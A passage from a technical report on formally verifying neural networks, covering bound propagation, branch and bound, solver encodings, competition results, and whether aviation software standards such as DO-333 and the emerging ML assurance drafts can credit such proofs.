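The tool substitutes these lines backwards through the layers until it has a linear function of the network's inputs, whose maximum over a box is easy to compute. In the example, let $z = x_1 - x_2$, so $l = -1$ and $u = 1$. The upper lines are $h_1 \le (1 + z)/2$ and $h_2 \le (1 - z)/2$. When the tool adds them, $z$ cancels and leaves $y \le 1$, which proves the property.

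The slope $\alpha$ of the lower line is a free choice, and it can decide whether a proof succeeds. The earlier one-input network, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$, has a true maximum of 1. For $x$ between 0 and 2, the first unit simply equals $x$, and the lower line for the second gives

$$y \le x - 2\alpha(x - 1).$$

With $\alpha = 0$ or $\alpha = 1$, this allows values up to 2. With $\alpha = 1/2$, the right-hand side is 1 for every $x$. The tool α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, searches for good slopes by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting them to tighten the bound. It runs these calculations on graphics processors, which can handle many subproblems at once.

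For smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid, a tool can also compute linear bounds. Schwartz and colleagues instead replace each smooth function with one made of straight pieces and add the largest possible error to the result. Using more pieces reduces the error but makes the proof harder, so their method selects which units get more pieces within a fixed total.

### Branch and bound

If the bounds are too loose, the tool can divide the problem into cases. In the two-input example, even plain intervals are enough after one split on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$:

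- If $x_1 \ge x_2$, then $h_2 = 0$ and $y = h_1 = x_1 - x_2 \le 1$.
- If $x_1 < x_2$, then $h_1 = 0$ and $y = h_2 = x_2 - x_1 \le 1$.

The two cases cover all inputs, so $y \le 1$ everywhere and the property holds.

Linear bounds solved that example without a split, but they are too loose for a slightly larger one. The larger example adds two units, $h_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and $h_4 = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2)$, and $y$ is now the sum of all four units. The linear bounds limit each pair to 1 and the total to 2, although the true maximum is still 1. Splitting on the sign of $x_1 - x_2$ alone leaves the bound at 2. Splitting on the sign of $x_1 + x_2 - 1$ as well gives four cases. In each case, $y$ is a single linear function, such as $2x_1 - 1$, and never exceeds 1.

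Branch and bound automates this procedure. The tool first bounds the output over all of $X$. If the bound proves the property, the tool stops. Otherwise it chooses a ReLU whose input can be either negative or positive, and creates two subproblems, one for each sign. It bounds the output in each subproblem, discards those where the property now holds, and splits the rest. Once every ReLU in a subproblem has a fixed sign, the network is linear there, and linear programming can determine exactly whether the property holds. For networks with few inputs, a tool may instead split the input box into smaller boxes, which also tightens the bounds.

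In the worst case, $n$ ReLUs produce $2^n$ subproblems, so a small network with 300 ReLUs would have about $10^{90}$. Tools finish because a good bound early in the search can eliminate many cases at once. Many ReLUs also need no split, because their input keeps the same sign throughout $X$. The number of ReLUs whose input can change sign depends partly on how engineers write the network. One set of competition benchmarks, Relusplitter, contains networks rewritten to compute the same function with more of these ReLUs, which makes the same property harder to prove.

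### SMT and mixed-integer encodings

A tool can also give the whole problem to a general-purpose solver. It usually uses the solver to search for a violation, an $x$ in $X$ for which $f(x)$ is not in $Y$. If the solver shows that no such $x$ exists, the property holds.

A mixed-integer program combines linear constraints with variables that must be whole numbers. For a ReLU $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(z)$ with $l \le z \le u$ and $l < 0 < u$, the constraints are

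$$h \ge 0, \quad h \ge z, \quad h \le z - l(1 - d), \quad h \le u d, \quad d \in \{0, 1\}.$$

The constraints force $h = z$ when $d = 1$ and $h = 0$ when $d = 0$. If a solver temporarily lets $d$ take any value between 0 and 1, they give the same upper line as linear bound propagation. Tighter values of $l$ and $u$ therefore help here too, and for smaller networks α,β-CROWN computes them first and passes them to a mixed-integer solver.

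Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine logical search with arithmetic. The logical part assumes that certain ReLUs are active, and the arithmetic part checks whether any input fits that assumption. In the two-input example, assuming that both units are active requires $x_1 > x_2$ and $x_2 > x_1$, which is impossible. The solver records this and never tries the combination again. In a larger network, one such record can rule out many later combinations. NeuralSAT, a current tool, works this way and uses bound propagation for the arithmetic.

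Reluplex, which Guy Katz and colleagues published in 2017, was an early SMT method for ReLU networks. It extended the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints, by temporarily allowing a ReLU's input and output values to be inconsistent. It then corrected the inconsistencies one at a time and split a ReLU into two cases only when repeated corrections failed. Its runs on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small collision avoidance networks, took from seconds to days, and some did not finish. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems in that benchmark, each within a limit of 116 seconds, though on newer hardware.

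### Following a set through time

For a closed loop, the tool alternates between the network and the model of the aircraft. It starts with the states in $S_0$ and computes a set containing every output the network can give for them. It then computes a set containing every state the model can reach until the next control update, and checks whether that set includes any unsafe states. The set at the end of the period becomes the starting set for the next round.

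Any looseness in the bounds carries over to the next step and can grow. Suppose the state is a single number $s$ between −1 and 1, the controller outputs $u = -s/2$, and the next state is $s + u$. The true next state is $s/2$, so the system settles towards zero. A tool that stores only intervals bounds $u$ between −0.5 and 0.5, then adds the intervals for $s$ and $u$ and computes that the next state lies between −1.5 and 1.5. After ten steps its bound is about 58, while the true state is within 0.001 of zero.

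Tools avoid this by storing sets in a form that records how the control depends on the state. One such form, the zonotope, expresses several quantities through shared variables. Here, $s = b$ and $u = -b/2$, with $b$ between −1 and 1, which gives the correct sum, $b/2$. Real dynamics are nonlinear, so the tools also use polynomials with an error term, and they often split the starting set into smaller pieces.

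These techniques can't always settle whether a property holds. In a spacecraft docking benchmark with a nonlinear speed limit, simulated runs stay stable, but the reachable set that the tool CORA computes "explodes over time", and none of the four tools in the 2026 comparison could decide the property. Proof time also depends on how engineers train the controller. CORA needed 412 seconds to prove that a robot with an ordinary controller avoids an obstacle and reaches its goal, but only about 2 seconds when the controller was trained on whole sets of states instead of single points.

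### Proved, refuted or unknown

A verification tool returns one of three answers. The first, "proved", means the property holds for every input in $X$, provided that the tool is sound and has no relevant bugs. The second is a counterexample, an input that violates the property. Anyone can check it by running the network on that input, which is much easier than checking a proof. Tools often look for counterexamples first, because finding one with a quick gradient-based search can make the longer analysis unnecessary.

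The remaining answer is "unknown", which includes timeouts and doesn't suggest that the property is false. In one closed-loop benchmark, the property to prove is that a quadrotor starting within 0.4 units of its nominal position and velocity settles at the right altitude. CORA proved this in 33 seconds. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 pieces and needed almost an hour. JuliaReach returned "unknown", and could prove the property only for a starting set a hundredth as wide in each direction. An applicant using only JuliaReach would have had no proof to submit, even though the controller satisfies its requirement.

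A complete method eventually replaces "unknown" with one of the other two answers. Urban and Miné explain that no fully automatic tool can do this for every program. It is possible in exact arithmetic for a ReLU network on a box of inputs, because the inputs to the ReLUs have finitely many combinations of signs and the problem is linear for each combination. Computer rounding complicates this, and some tools in the competition returned wrong answers.

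Two of the competition's tools, NNV and n2v, can also use sampled data to give a probabilistic guarantee for larger networks. The guarantee may be useful evidence, but the method isn't a sound formal analysis in DO-333's sense.

### How hard the problem is

Sasaki and colleagues note that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Specifically, the NP-complete problem is deciding whether $X$ contains a violation. If someone supplies the correct on or off state of every ReLU, linear programming can confirm the violation quickly. But finding those states is at least as hard as 3-SAT, a standard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each with three true-or-false variables, some perhaps negated, and the task is to find values that satisfy every clause.

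To translate the formula into a network, let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. The clause "$a$ or $b$ or not $c$" fails only if $a$ and $b$ are 0 and $c$ is 1. In that case $\mathrm{ReLU}(c - a - b)$ equals 1, and otherwise it equals 0. A network with one such unit for each clause can add up the failures, and a few further units detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. A tool that decides whether the sum can reach zero has solved the formula. The competition includes 100 networks built on this principle, from random formulas with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved all of them. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and many individual problems are much easier.

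Until recently, computer scientists thought exponential running time was probably unavoidable, usually because of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026, an OpenAI model refuted the hypothesis (Lance Fortnow, "The Exponential Time Refutation", *Computational Complexity* blog, 2026). Aaronson (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly $\exp(n/\sqrt{\log n})$ for $n$ variables, which grows more slowly than any exponential $c^n$ with $c > 1$. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains another refutation, with a computer-checked proof.

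Claims that ReLU verification must take exponential time therefore no longer have this support. Whether a polynomial-time method exists depends on whether P equals NP, which is still an open question. The new result doesn't automatically give a subexponential method for networks, since translating a network with $n$ ReLUs into 3-SAT may require far more than $n$ variables.

The refutation doesn't change practical tools. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, and no computer could store an input larger than that. Engineers still can't know in advance whether a given proof will finish. The best guide is how existing tools perform on similar networks.

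### The scale that tools have reached

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that runs verification tools on common problems, using hardware of equal cost. Each problem consists of a network, a property and a time limit. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports eight teams and 16 benchmarks in the main track. The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 benchmarks.

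In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 and found a counterexample in 1,182. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, came second with 3,108. SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, solved 1,551. It searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds on problems without splitting them into subproblems. It found 1,007 counterexamples, almost as many as α,β-CROWN, but only 544 proofs, so the more elaborate methods help mostly with proving properties.

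| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Inputs | Problems | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
| Collins remaining useful life | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 62 | 100% |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 80% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 88.5% |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 61.5% |
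| Binarised traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 45 | 80%, all counterexamples |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 100% |

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The tool solved every problem for VGG-16, although some of those problems let only one pixel change. It solved less than two thirds of the problems for the vision transformers, which are about two thousand times smaller. Transformers multiply quantities together and use other operations that are harder to bound than ReLUs. No tool proved any property of the traffic sign networks, which round their internal values to −1 or 1.

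The percentages also don't measure success on typical inputs, because the organisers and participants choose many problems for their difficulty. The CIFAR-100 set, for example, excludes images that basic linear bounds can handle. Ladner and colleagues report a trial that gives a fairer impression, using six image classifiers trained with the aim of making them easy to verify. α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness problems and ran out of time on 5% of them, and on 14% for the worst network. One network classified 84% of its test images correctly, but the tool could certify only 66%.

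Of the networks in this table, the remaining-life networks from Collins are closest to the numerical functions an applicant might submit first, and seven tools solved all 62 of their problems. Closed-loop controllers are still much smaller. None in the 2026 comparison by Sasaki and colleagues had more than 1,000 neurons or more than five hidden layers, yet some properties remained undecided. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and also list scaling to large models and limited real-world validation among the persistent problems.

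## Whether DO-333 applies to a trained network

Verification tools can now prove useful properties of some networks, but an authority gives credit only for evidence that helps satisfy an objective. An applicant who wants DO-333 credit for a proof about a trained network has to defend an argument with six premises:

1. The trained network is something that DO-178C recognises, such as a set of requirements, a design or code.
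2. The network is a formal model in DO-333's sense.
3. The proved properties express the network's requirements, so someone must have written those requirements as sets of inputs and acceptable outputs.
4. The analysis is sound, both in its algorithm and in the tool that runs it.
5. The result still holds for the executable object code, after conversion and compilation.
6. The properties are complete enough to exclude unintended behaviour, which takes requirements that cover every input in the ODD.

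DO-333 applies only if the network is a formal model and the analysis is sound. Otherwise, the applicant has no formal analysis in DO-333's sense and can claim no credit under it. A proof that meets both conditions but doesn't carry over to the object code may still earn credit for the design. If the proved properties are incomplete, the proof may still show compliance with some requirements, but it can't replace structural coverage.

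### Where the weights belong in DO-178C

DO-178C has no category for weights that a training algorithm computed. An applicant could try to present them as low-level requirements, as a design model under DO-331, or as parameter data.

| Reading of the weights | Traceability | Coverage | What a proof could support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level requirements | Each weight traces down to a constant in the code, but not up to a requirement | A few tests run all the code | Low-level requirements comply with high-level ones |
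| Design model | The network traces up as a single block | Needs a coverage measure for networks | The design complies with its requirements |
| Parameter data | The data file traces up as a whole | Applies only to the generic code that reads the file | The file's contents are correct |

The two-unit network $y = \max(0, x) - 2\max(0, x - 1)$ is small enough to try each reading on. Suppose its high-level requirement is that $y$ must not exceed 1 for any $x$ between 0 and 2.

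Low-level requirements must be detailed enough to code from directly, and the weights and layer equations easily are. Proving $y \le 1$ shows that these low-level requirements comply with the high-level requirement, an objective for which DO-333 already accepts formal analysis.

Tracing the weights up to the requirements is harder. A traceability proof has to show that every part of the design is necessary. The second unit is necessary because without it $y$ would equal $x$ and reach 2. But any weight of −1 or lower on that unit would keep $y$ at or below 1, so the requirement doesn't explain why the weight is −2. In a collision avoidance network with 13,000 parameters, engineers usually can't even explain why a particular unit is there. The applicant could declare all the weights to be derived requirements, which don't need a parent requirement. The safety assessors would then have to check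 13,000 numbers for hazards, and the justification for every one would be that it lowered the error in training.

In DO-331, a design model defines the software's internal structure and how data and control flow through it. A network diagram does that too. Cofer's cockpit display project is a partial precedent, since its design diagrams served as the low-level requirements. However, engineers had placed every block in those diagrams deliberately. An applicant would probably have to treat a whole network as one block, and an auditor who followed the trace link from that block would learn which requirement the network serves but not the reasons for what is inside it.

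DO-331 also calls for model coverage analysis, which measures how thoroughly tests written from the requirements exercise the model, and can reveal functions that the requirements don't include. An obvious measure for a network is whether the tests switch every ReLU both on and off. In the example, the inputs −1 and 2 do this, since both units are off at −1 and on at 2. But neither input lies between 0 and 1, where only the first unit is on.

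Redman, Ward and Carrico (2020), in *Final Report AFE 87*, reviewed several proposals for testing networks by coverage. They found that each study had defined its own criteria, with too little connection to established ones such as decision coverage. They also rejected code coverage of the program that runs the network, comparing it to judging an operating system by how much of the hypervisor, the software that hosts it, the tests had run.

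Parameter data is DO-178C's term for data that changes what the software does without changing the object code, such as a separately loaded table of limits. An applicant may verify this data separately from the code if certain conditions are met, including that the code correctly handles every file with the permitted structure and that the applicant can verify all behaviour that results from the file's contents. Treating a network's weights as parameter data matches how engineers often build network software, as a general program that multiplies and adds, with the weights in a file.

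Redman and colleagues describe a related case in which learned values cause little difficulty. A learning algorithm tunes the feedback loops of a flight control system, and engineers then fix the resulting values in a conventional controller. They can check the controller with established methods, such as computing its gain and phase margins, which measure how close it is to instability. It doesn't matter that an algorithm found the values, because engineers understand what a feedback gain does.

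The general program that runs a network puts hardly any limit on the function its weights produce, so checking that every weight lies in its permitted range reveals almost nothing about the network's behaviour. Nearly all the work is in verifying the behaviour the weights produce. Tests can only sample that behaviour, whereas a proof can establish some of its properties for a whole range of inputs.

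An applicant can fit a network into DO-178C's categories, but no category explains the weights the way traceability normally explains a design. The strongest case is for classifying the network as low-level requirements or a design model, where DO-333 already has an objective that the proof could help meet. At level D, which has no objectives for low-level requirements, the applicant could skip this classification and claim only that the object code complies with the high-level requirements, but that claim depends heavily on property preservation.

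### A network as a formal model

It is easier to show that a frozen network is a formal model, because its equations give exactly one output for each input. For the low-fuel warning, the engineers needed a mathematical description of the programming language before they could prove anything, while a network is already a mathematical function.

Once a network's weights are frozen, its outputs don't involve chance, and Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the outputs of such models as "neither random nor unpredictable". EUROCAE's page for its AI working group seems to contradict this by describing AI systems as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". Training does usually involve chance, because it starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. A network that kept learning in service would be a problem, since any proof would be about weights that the aircraft no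 longer used. Redman and colleagues expected the first uses in commercial aviation to exclude such networks, partly because they fall outside configuration control, the record of exactly which version is installed.

The applicant still has to settle some details that the equations leave open. Computers round floating-point results after each operation, so the order of operations can matter. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers around 100,000,000 are 8 apart, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged. The sum

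$$100{,}000{,}000 + 1 - 100{,}000{,}000$$

is therefore 0 if the computer works from left to right, but 1 if it cancels the large numbers first. Two programs with identical weights can give slightly different outputs for this reason, and a parallel processor may even change the order between runs. To give the model a precise meaning, the applicant can specify the number format and the order of operations. Alternatively, the model can use exact arithmetic, with a separate bound on the rounding error.

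The names of operations can also be ambiguous. For example, if a network file specifies that an image is "resized", two programs may calculate the pixels at the edge differently. The applicant needs a definition of each operation that the verification tool and the aircraft software both follow.

The model also needs clear boundaries. Suppose an engineer proves a property for temperatures from −40 to 50 °C, but other code scales those temperatures to a range of 0 to 1 before the network receives them. The property then concerns both the network and the scaling code, so the scaling must be either part of the model or a justified assumption.

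A frozen feed-forward network can still meet DO-333's definition, but the applicant has to write down the details and show that the verification tool uses the same ones.

### What earlier studies concluded about existing standards

The Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), a research cooperative, ran the AFE 87 study with project members including Airbus, Boeing, Collins, NASA and the FAA. They concluded that current guidance is "necessary but insufficient" for machine learning. Software that runs a network should still meet the intent of the existing standards, but those standards don't resolve the problems with requirements and traceability. Redman and colleagues didn't accept a training set as a substitute for a specification, because the set may be incomplete or unrepresentative and guarantees nothing about other inputs.

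They also pointed out that if applicants have less confidence in a network than in conventional software, they may need to rethink aircraft designs that run identical software on several computers. Safety assessors don't calculate a failure probability for software. They assume that meeting the objectives for its level makes a dangerous design error sufficiently unlikely. Running identical software on several computers protects against hardware faults but not against an error that every copy shares, so these designs rely on the same assumption.

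Redman and colleagues thought proof might eventually fill part of the gap. They considered Reluplex sound but limited to small networks such as those of ACAS Xu, and noted that even a simple network for reading handwritten digits may have 630,016 ReLUs. They suggested that better techniques might "form the foundation for a new class of authoritative guidance", so they seem to have expected networks to need new guidance.

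As an alternative, they considered the Overarching Properties, an FAA initiative under which an applicant argues directly that a system has three properties. Its defined behaviour must be what people want (intent), its implementation must match that definition (correctness), and anything extra must be harmless (innocuity). A proof about a network could support correctness. But the applicant would still need good requirements and a way to exclude harmful extras, and Redman and colleagues didn't expect either to become easier to show.

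In April 2021, the committee now drafting ARP6983/ED-324 published a gap analysis, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, usually cited as AIR6988. Its stated purpose was to understand "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used" for AI. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it found that the standards for systems, software and hardware were not designed for specifications that come from data. The FAA and EASA have endorsed the concerns in AIR6988 and AFE 87. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also describes existing standards as insufficient, including DO-200B, which covers the processing of aeronautical data. Treating the weights as data therefore wouldn't avoid the problem.

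Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, researchers at the Technical University of Munich and NASA, reached a more favourable conclusion for less critical systems. They studied a network that finds and reads airport signs in camera images. In 2022 they argued that a low-criticality (level D) system could meet all the objectives of the existing standards if its developers followed certain restrictions on the machine learning workflow. In a 2023 follow-up, they and their colleagues proposed a level C version with two dissimilar networks, so that an error in one would be less likely to go unnoticed.

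These results are compatible with AFE 87. Level D avoids the problems with low-level requirements and coverage, and the level C design relies on redundancy rather than on explaining either network's weights. It isn't clear that EASA would accept the level C argument. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA does not allow a network's assurance level to be reduced merely because the network is part of a larger system.

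### How ARP6983/ED-324 divides the work

The draft ARP6983/ED-324 leaves DO-178C unchanged and adds a layer for learning assurance, which covers the first V of the W-shaped process, up to the verified model. Engineers then implement the model under DO-178C and its supplements, or under DO-254 if it runs in custom hardware. Under the draft, an ML constituent can contain several software and hardware items or form part of one.

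Under this division, the software engineers receive the trained model as a description of what to compute. They have to show that the code computes it correctly, but not that it is a good function to compute. They can use DO-333 for this as they would for other software. Suppose a layer adds up 100 products of 8-bit numbers whose magnitudes are at most 127. Each product can be as large as 16,129, so adding three can overflow a signed 16-bit integer. The full sum can reach 1,612,900, which fits in 32 bits. An engineer could prove that the 32-bit version never overflows and claim DO-333 credit for the proof. The proof would be just as valid for a badly trained network, because it depends only on the limit of 127 and not on the particular weights.

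A proof that the network's output stays within safe limits belongs to the learning assurance layer, which has its own objectives. DO-333 modifies the objectives of DO-178C, so it applies directly only to the software that implements the model. An applicant who wants DO-333 to cover the trained model as well needs the authority's agreement for each project. The applicant could, for example, propose that the proof meet DO-333's conditions on notation, soundness and assumptions.

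Splitting the work this way leaves a gap between the trained model and its implementation. Bezzecchi and colleagues explain that engineers have to assess the implemented model's fidelity to the trained one after integration, because they can't verify it by looking at individual software or hardware items. So separate, correct proofs of the model and the code may not together form a proof about the system on the aircraft.

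The public descriptions of the draft don't establish what role formal methods will have. Neither the August 2025 slides by SAE International and EUROCAE nor the account of the draft's processes by Bezzecchi and colleagues mentions them. The slides describe a "performance-based approach", in which safety depends on performance thresholds and acceptable error. This approach doesn't suit proofs well. If a requirement allows the network to be wrong in 1% of cases, a proof that covers every input can't show that the network meets it, because the proof contains no information about how often each input occurs. A proof could still show that errors stay below a dangerous size.

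The FAA is instead concerned that the draft puts more emphasis on the development process than on evaluating the finished model. It wants applicants to set requirements for several characteristics of the model and to provide evidence for each. One is sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when the input does, and a local robustness proof addresses this directly. Others, such as expected error and level of confidence, are statistical. A proof could therefore supply only part of the evidence the FAA wants.

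### The status of the new guidance

ARP6983/ED-324 is still a draft and behind schedule. SAE International's first ballot, which closed in April 2025, produced about 1,800 comments, and EUROCAE held an open consultation that summer. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gave a target of the third quarter of 2026, which has since moved to the end of December. A guide with supporting information and a report on use cases should follow in mid-2027.

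DO-333 probably won't change soon. EUROCAE's list of documents to reopen doesn't include ED-216, the European version of DO-333. The group responsible for aviation software standards has agreed to reopen the European versions of DO-330, on tool qualification, and DO-331, on models, with new editions expected in 2029 and 2030. A revised DO-331 could clarify whether a network counts as a design model, but not in time for the first applicants.

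EASA is also writing rules, and in November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposed set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. NPA 2025-07 refers to the draft of ED-324, and Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA was worried the standard might not be ready in time to support its rules.

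### Limits on criticality

The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 goes no higher than level C, so an applicant can't use it if the safety assessment assigns level A or B. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will initially accept only models from offline supervised learning, with no level A or B items in the ML constituent.

In June 2026, EASA released a third issue of its concept paper for comment (EASA, 2026). This draft guidance adds reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules or logic. It also explores advanced automation that doesn't require a human user to be present. Covering more techniques doesn't by itself raise the permitted assurance level.

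The FAA has taken a less formal approach. Its 2024 roadmap recommends starting with narrow functions of low criticality, such as level D advisory systems, and expanding as experience grows, but it doesn't set detailed certification rules. The roadmap also distinguishes "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt. The FAA plans to approve only learned AI at first.

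These limits apply however strong the applicant's evidence is. Under ARP6983/ED-324, even a complete proof of every requirement wouldn't make a level B network eligible. Yet DO-333 offers the most at levels A and B, because the tests and coverage measurements that a proof could replace are most demanding there.

In 2023, Darren Cofer proposed instead allowing simple networks up to level A if the applicant had proof or similarly strong evidence. The structure of DO-178C gives this idea some support. The problems with low-level requirements and coverage begin at level C, which the draft standard permits. Holloway and Graydon found that level A differs from level B only in the confidence it requires, and for a small network with precise requirements, a proof can provide more confidence than any practical number of tests.

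In its slides, the committee explains the limit at level C as a guard against "novelty uncertainties", that is, as caution about an unfamiliar technology. This caution is reasonable, because a proof doesn't reveal a missing requirement, which would have much worse consequences at level A. It is a reason to gain experience before raising the limit, but it doesn't show that networks of every size need the same limit. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who include Cofer, report that the committee has not yet agreed on initial guidance for levels A and B.

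### The Recommended Cruise Level case

The FAA has already agreed on a means of compliance for one airborne neural network. Collins's cruise altitude network, Recommended Cruise Level, went through the FAA's issue paper process. An issue paper records how the FAA and an applicant will resolve a question that existing guidance doesn't settle. Collins deliberately chose a simple function for this trial. The network is level D because it only makes recommendations and the pilot always decides whether to follow them.

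Collins began with a white paper that described the network's architecture, intended use and operational design domain (ODD), where the training data came from and how engineers prepared it, and the tools and settings they used in training. For verification, Collins supplied test results showing that the trained model met its requirements for accuracy, reliability and the advisory function. The FAA and Collins then agreed how this kind of evidence could satisfy the airworthiness requirements, and recorded this in an approved issue paper, SP06883WI-Q. The issue paper applies to several Technical Standard Orders, which are the FAA's minimum performance standards for particular types of equipment.

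Bezzecchi and colleagues mention no proof among this evidence, even though Cofer, a co-author, works at Collins and helped write NASA's DO-333 case studies. A proof might have added little. For example, Collins could have proved that the network never recommends an altitude above the aircraft's maximum, but a line of conventional code that caps the function's output would give the same guarantee, and DO-178C already covers such code. Redman and colleagues recommended a broader version of this approach, in which a conventionally developed monitor watches a learned component and switches to a backup if necessary.

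The case is a precedent for getting a neural network through the existing process with data and tests, but not for DO-333 credit. Published accounts of other early work don't provide a precedent for that credit either. Bezzecchi and colleagues wrote that EASA had received several applications and expected its first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but they don't describe any credit for a proof. In September, EASA (2026) summarized its AI work for Asia-Pacific regulators and listed guidance, proposed rules and research, but no such credit.

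The closest public example is EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, in which EASA and Collins applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. They found that these methods could help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for a set of EASA's learning assurance objectives. But ForMuLA was a research project, and the network's output supports maintenance on the ground.

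## Learning assurance objectives that a proof can meet

ForMuLA tested formal methods against the objectives in EASA's 2024 concept paper. Those objectives apply to the trained model, which DO-333 doesn't directly cover. An applicant in Europe with a proof about a trained network would therefore look first in the concept paper for an objective that the proof could help satisfy.

### Seven objectives and their status

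In the concept paper, objectives labelled LM cover learning management, from choosing a model to verifying the trained one, and those labelled IMP cover implementation. For most of them, EASA gives an "anticipated" means of compliance that describes the evidence it expects to accept, but it warns that the paper isn't definitive guidance. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* points out that EASA doesn't specify which tools and processes to use. The last two columns below therefore give this report's assessment of what a proof could do, not EASA's.

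| Objective | What the applicant must provide | What a proof can do | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM-10 | Verification of the trained model against its requirements | Satisfy it for some requirements | Many requirements are input-output properties, but others are statistical |
| LM-11 | An analysis of the learning algorithm's stability | Very little | The objective concerns training, and a proof concerns one finished network |
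| LM-12 | Verification of the trained model's stability over the whole ODD | Satisfy it for small networks with few inputs; support it for others | Local proofs rarely cover the whole ODD |
| LM-13 | Verification of the trained model's robustness in adverse conditions | Support it | Engineers can describe only some adverse conditions as sets of inputs |
| LM-14 | A check of the generalisation bounds on test data | Nothing for a statistical bound | A proof contains no information about how often inputs occur |
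| IMP-09 | Verification of the inference model's stability | The same as for LM-12 | The proof must also hold for the converted network |
| IMP-10 | Verification of the inference model's robustness in adverse conditions | The same as for LM-13 | The proof must also hold for the converted network |

These numbers come from Issue 2 of the concept paper, which EASA published in March 2024. It is still the latest finished version, and EASA can already apply it to a particular aircraft by referring to it in a certification review item. EASA has since published two proposals. NPA 2025-07, from November 2025, proposes specifications in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's AI Act, which sets requirements for high-risk AI systems, including accuracy and robustness. Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper was open for comments until 12 August 2026, and EASA still listed it as a proposal in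 December.

### Stability and robustness

EASA uses "stability" for what verification papers call local robustness, and gives sensor noise as its example of a small input change. It uses "robustness" for behaviour in adverse conditions, such as snow or fog in front of a camera.

A network might estimate the remaining life of a bearing from vibration readings. The effect of a healthy sensor reading 2% too high is a matter of stability, while the effect of a loose sensor reading half the true vibration is a matter of robustness. A local robustness proof that allows each reading to change by 2% covers only the healthy sensor. Despite its name, the proof is therefore evidence for LM-12, which concerns stability, rather than LM-13, which concerns robustness.

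Adversarial inputs, which a person or a search algorithm has chosen to make the network fail, can fall under either stability or robustness. EASA classes them under robustness, even though many are tiny changes to ordinary inputs. Cofer (2023), in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, relates them to stability. He uses "robustness" for the response to inputs near the boundary of the ODD, and compares those inputs to the abnormal inputs in DO-178C's robustness tests.

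The MLEAP Consortium's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) explains that ISO/IEC standards tend to use "robustness" in another sense, which covers both regular and adverse inputs. The report came out of a two-year study of EASA's objectives, which the agency commissioned from Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and Numalis, a company that specialises in formal methods for AI.

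The FAA's "sensitivity" is closest to EASA's stability. A local robustness proof limits how much the output can change within a neighbourhood of inputs, but not how steeply, because the whole permitted change could happen in a tiny part of that neighbourhood. If a requirement limits the slope, the applicant has to prove a different property.

### Meeting requirements (LM-10)

LM-10 resembles the DO-178C objectives for compliance with requirements. A proof can help meet it in the same way it helps meet those objectives, if an engineer has written the requirement as an input-output property.

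Cofer gives the example of a collision avoidance network that Boeing developed. He, Cong Liu and Denis Osipychev analysed it with Marabou, a neural network verification tool. When an intruder was flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, the network always turned the aircraft away from it. But the analysis also found an unintended behaviour: the aircraft didn't turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance. An applicant could submit the first result as evidence for LM-10, but the developers would have to fix the unintended behaviour before the network met its requirements. The developers appear to have trained the network by reinforcement learning, which EASA's guidance covers only from Proposed Issue 03 onwards.

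For LM-10, EASA recommends requirements-based testing and an analysis to confirm that the test cases cover every requirement. It doesn't mention proof. However, under LM-16, where the applicant confirms that verification of the trained model is complete, EASA asks for coverage of the requirements by "verification methods". This broader wording leaves room for an applicant to propose a proof for some requirements. Once engineers have integrated the inference model into the ML constituent, though, EASA describes requirements-based testing as necessary.

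Some requirements under LM-10 are about performance on data. For example, an applicant might require the average error on the test data to be below ten hours. Engineers can calculate this average by running the network on the test data, so a proof would add nothing.

### Training again (LM-11)

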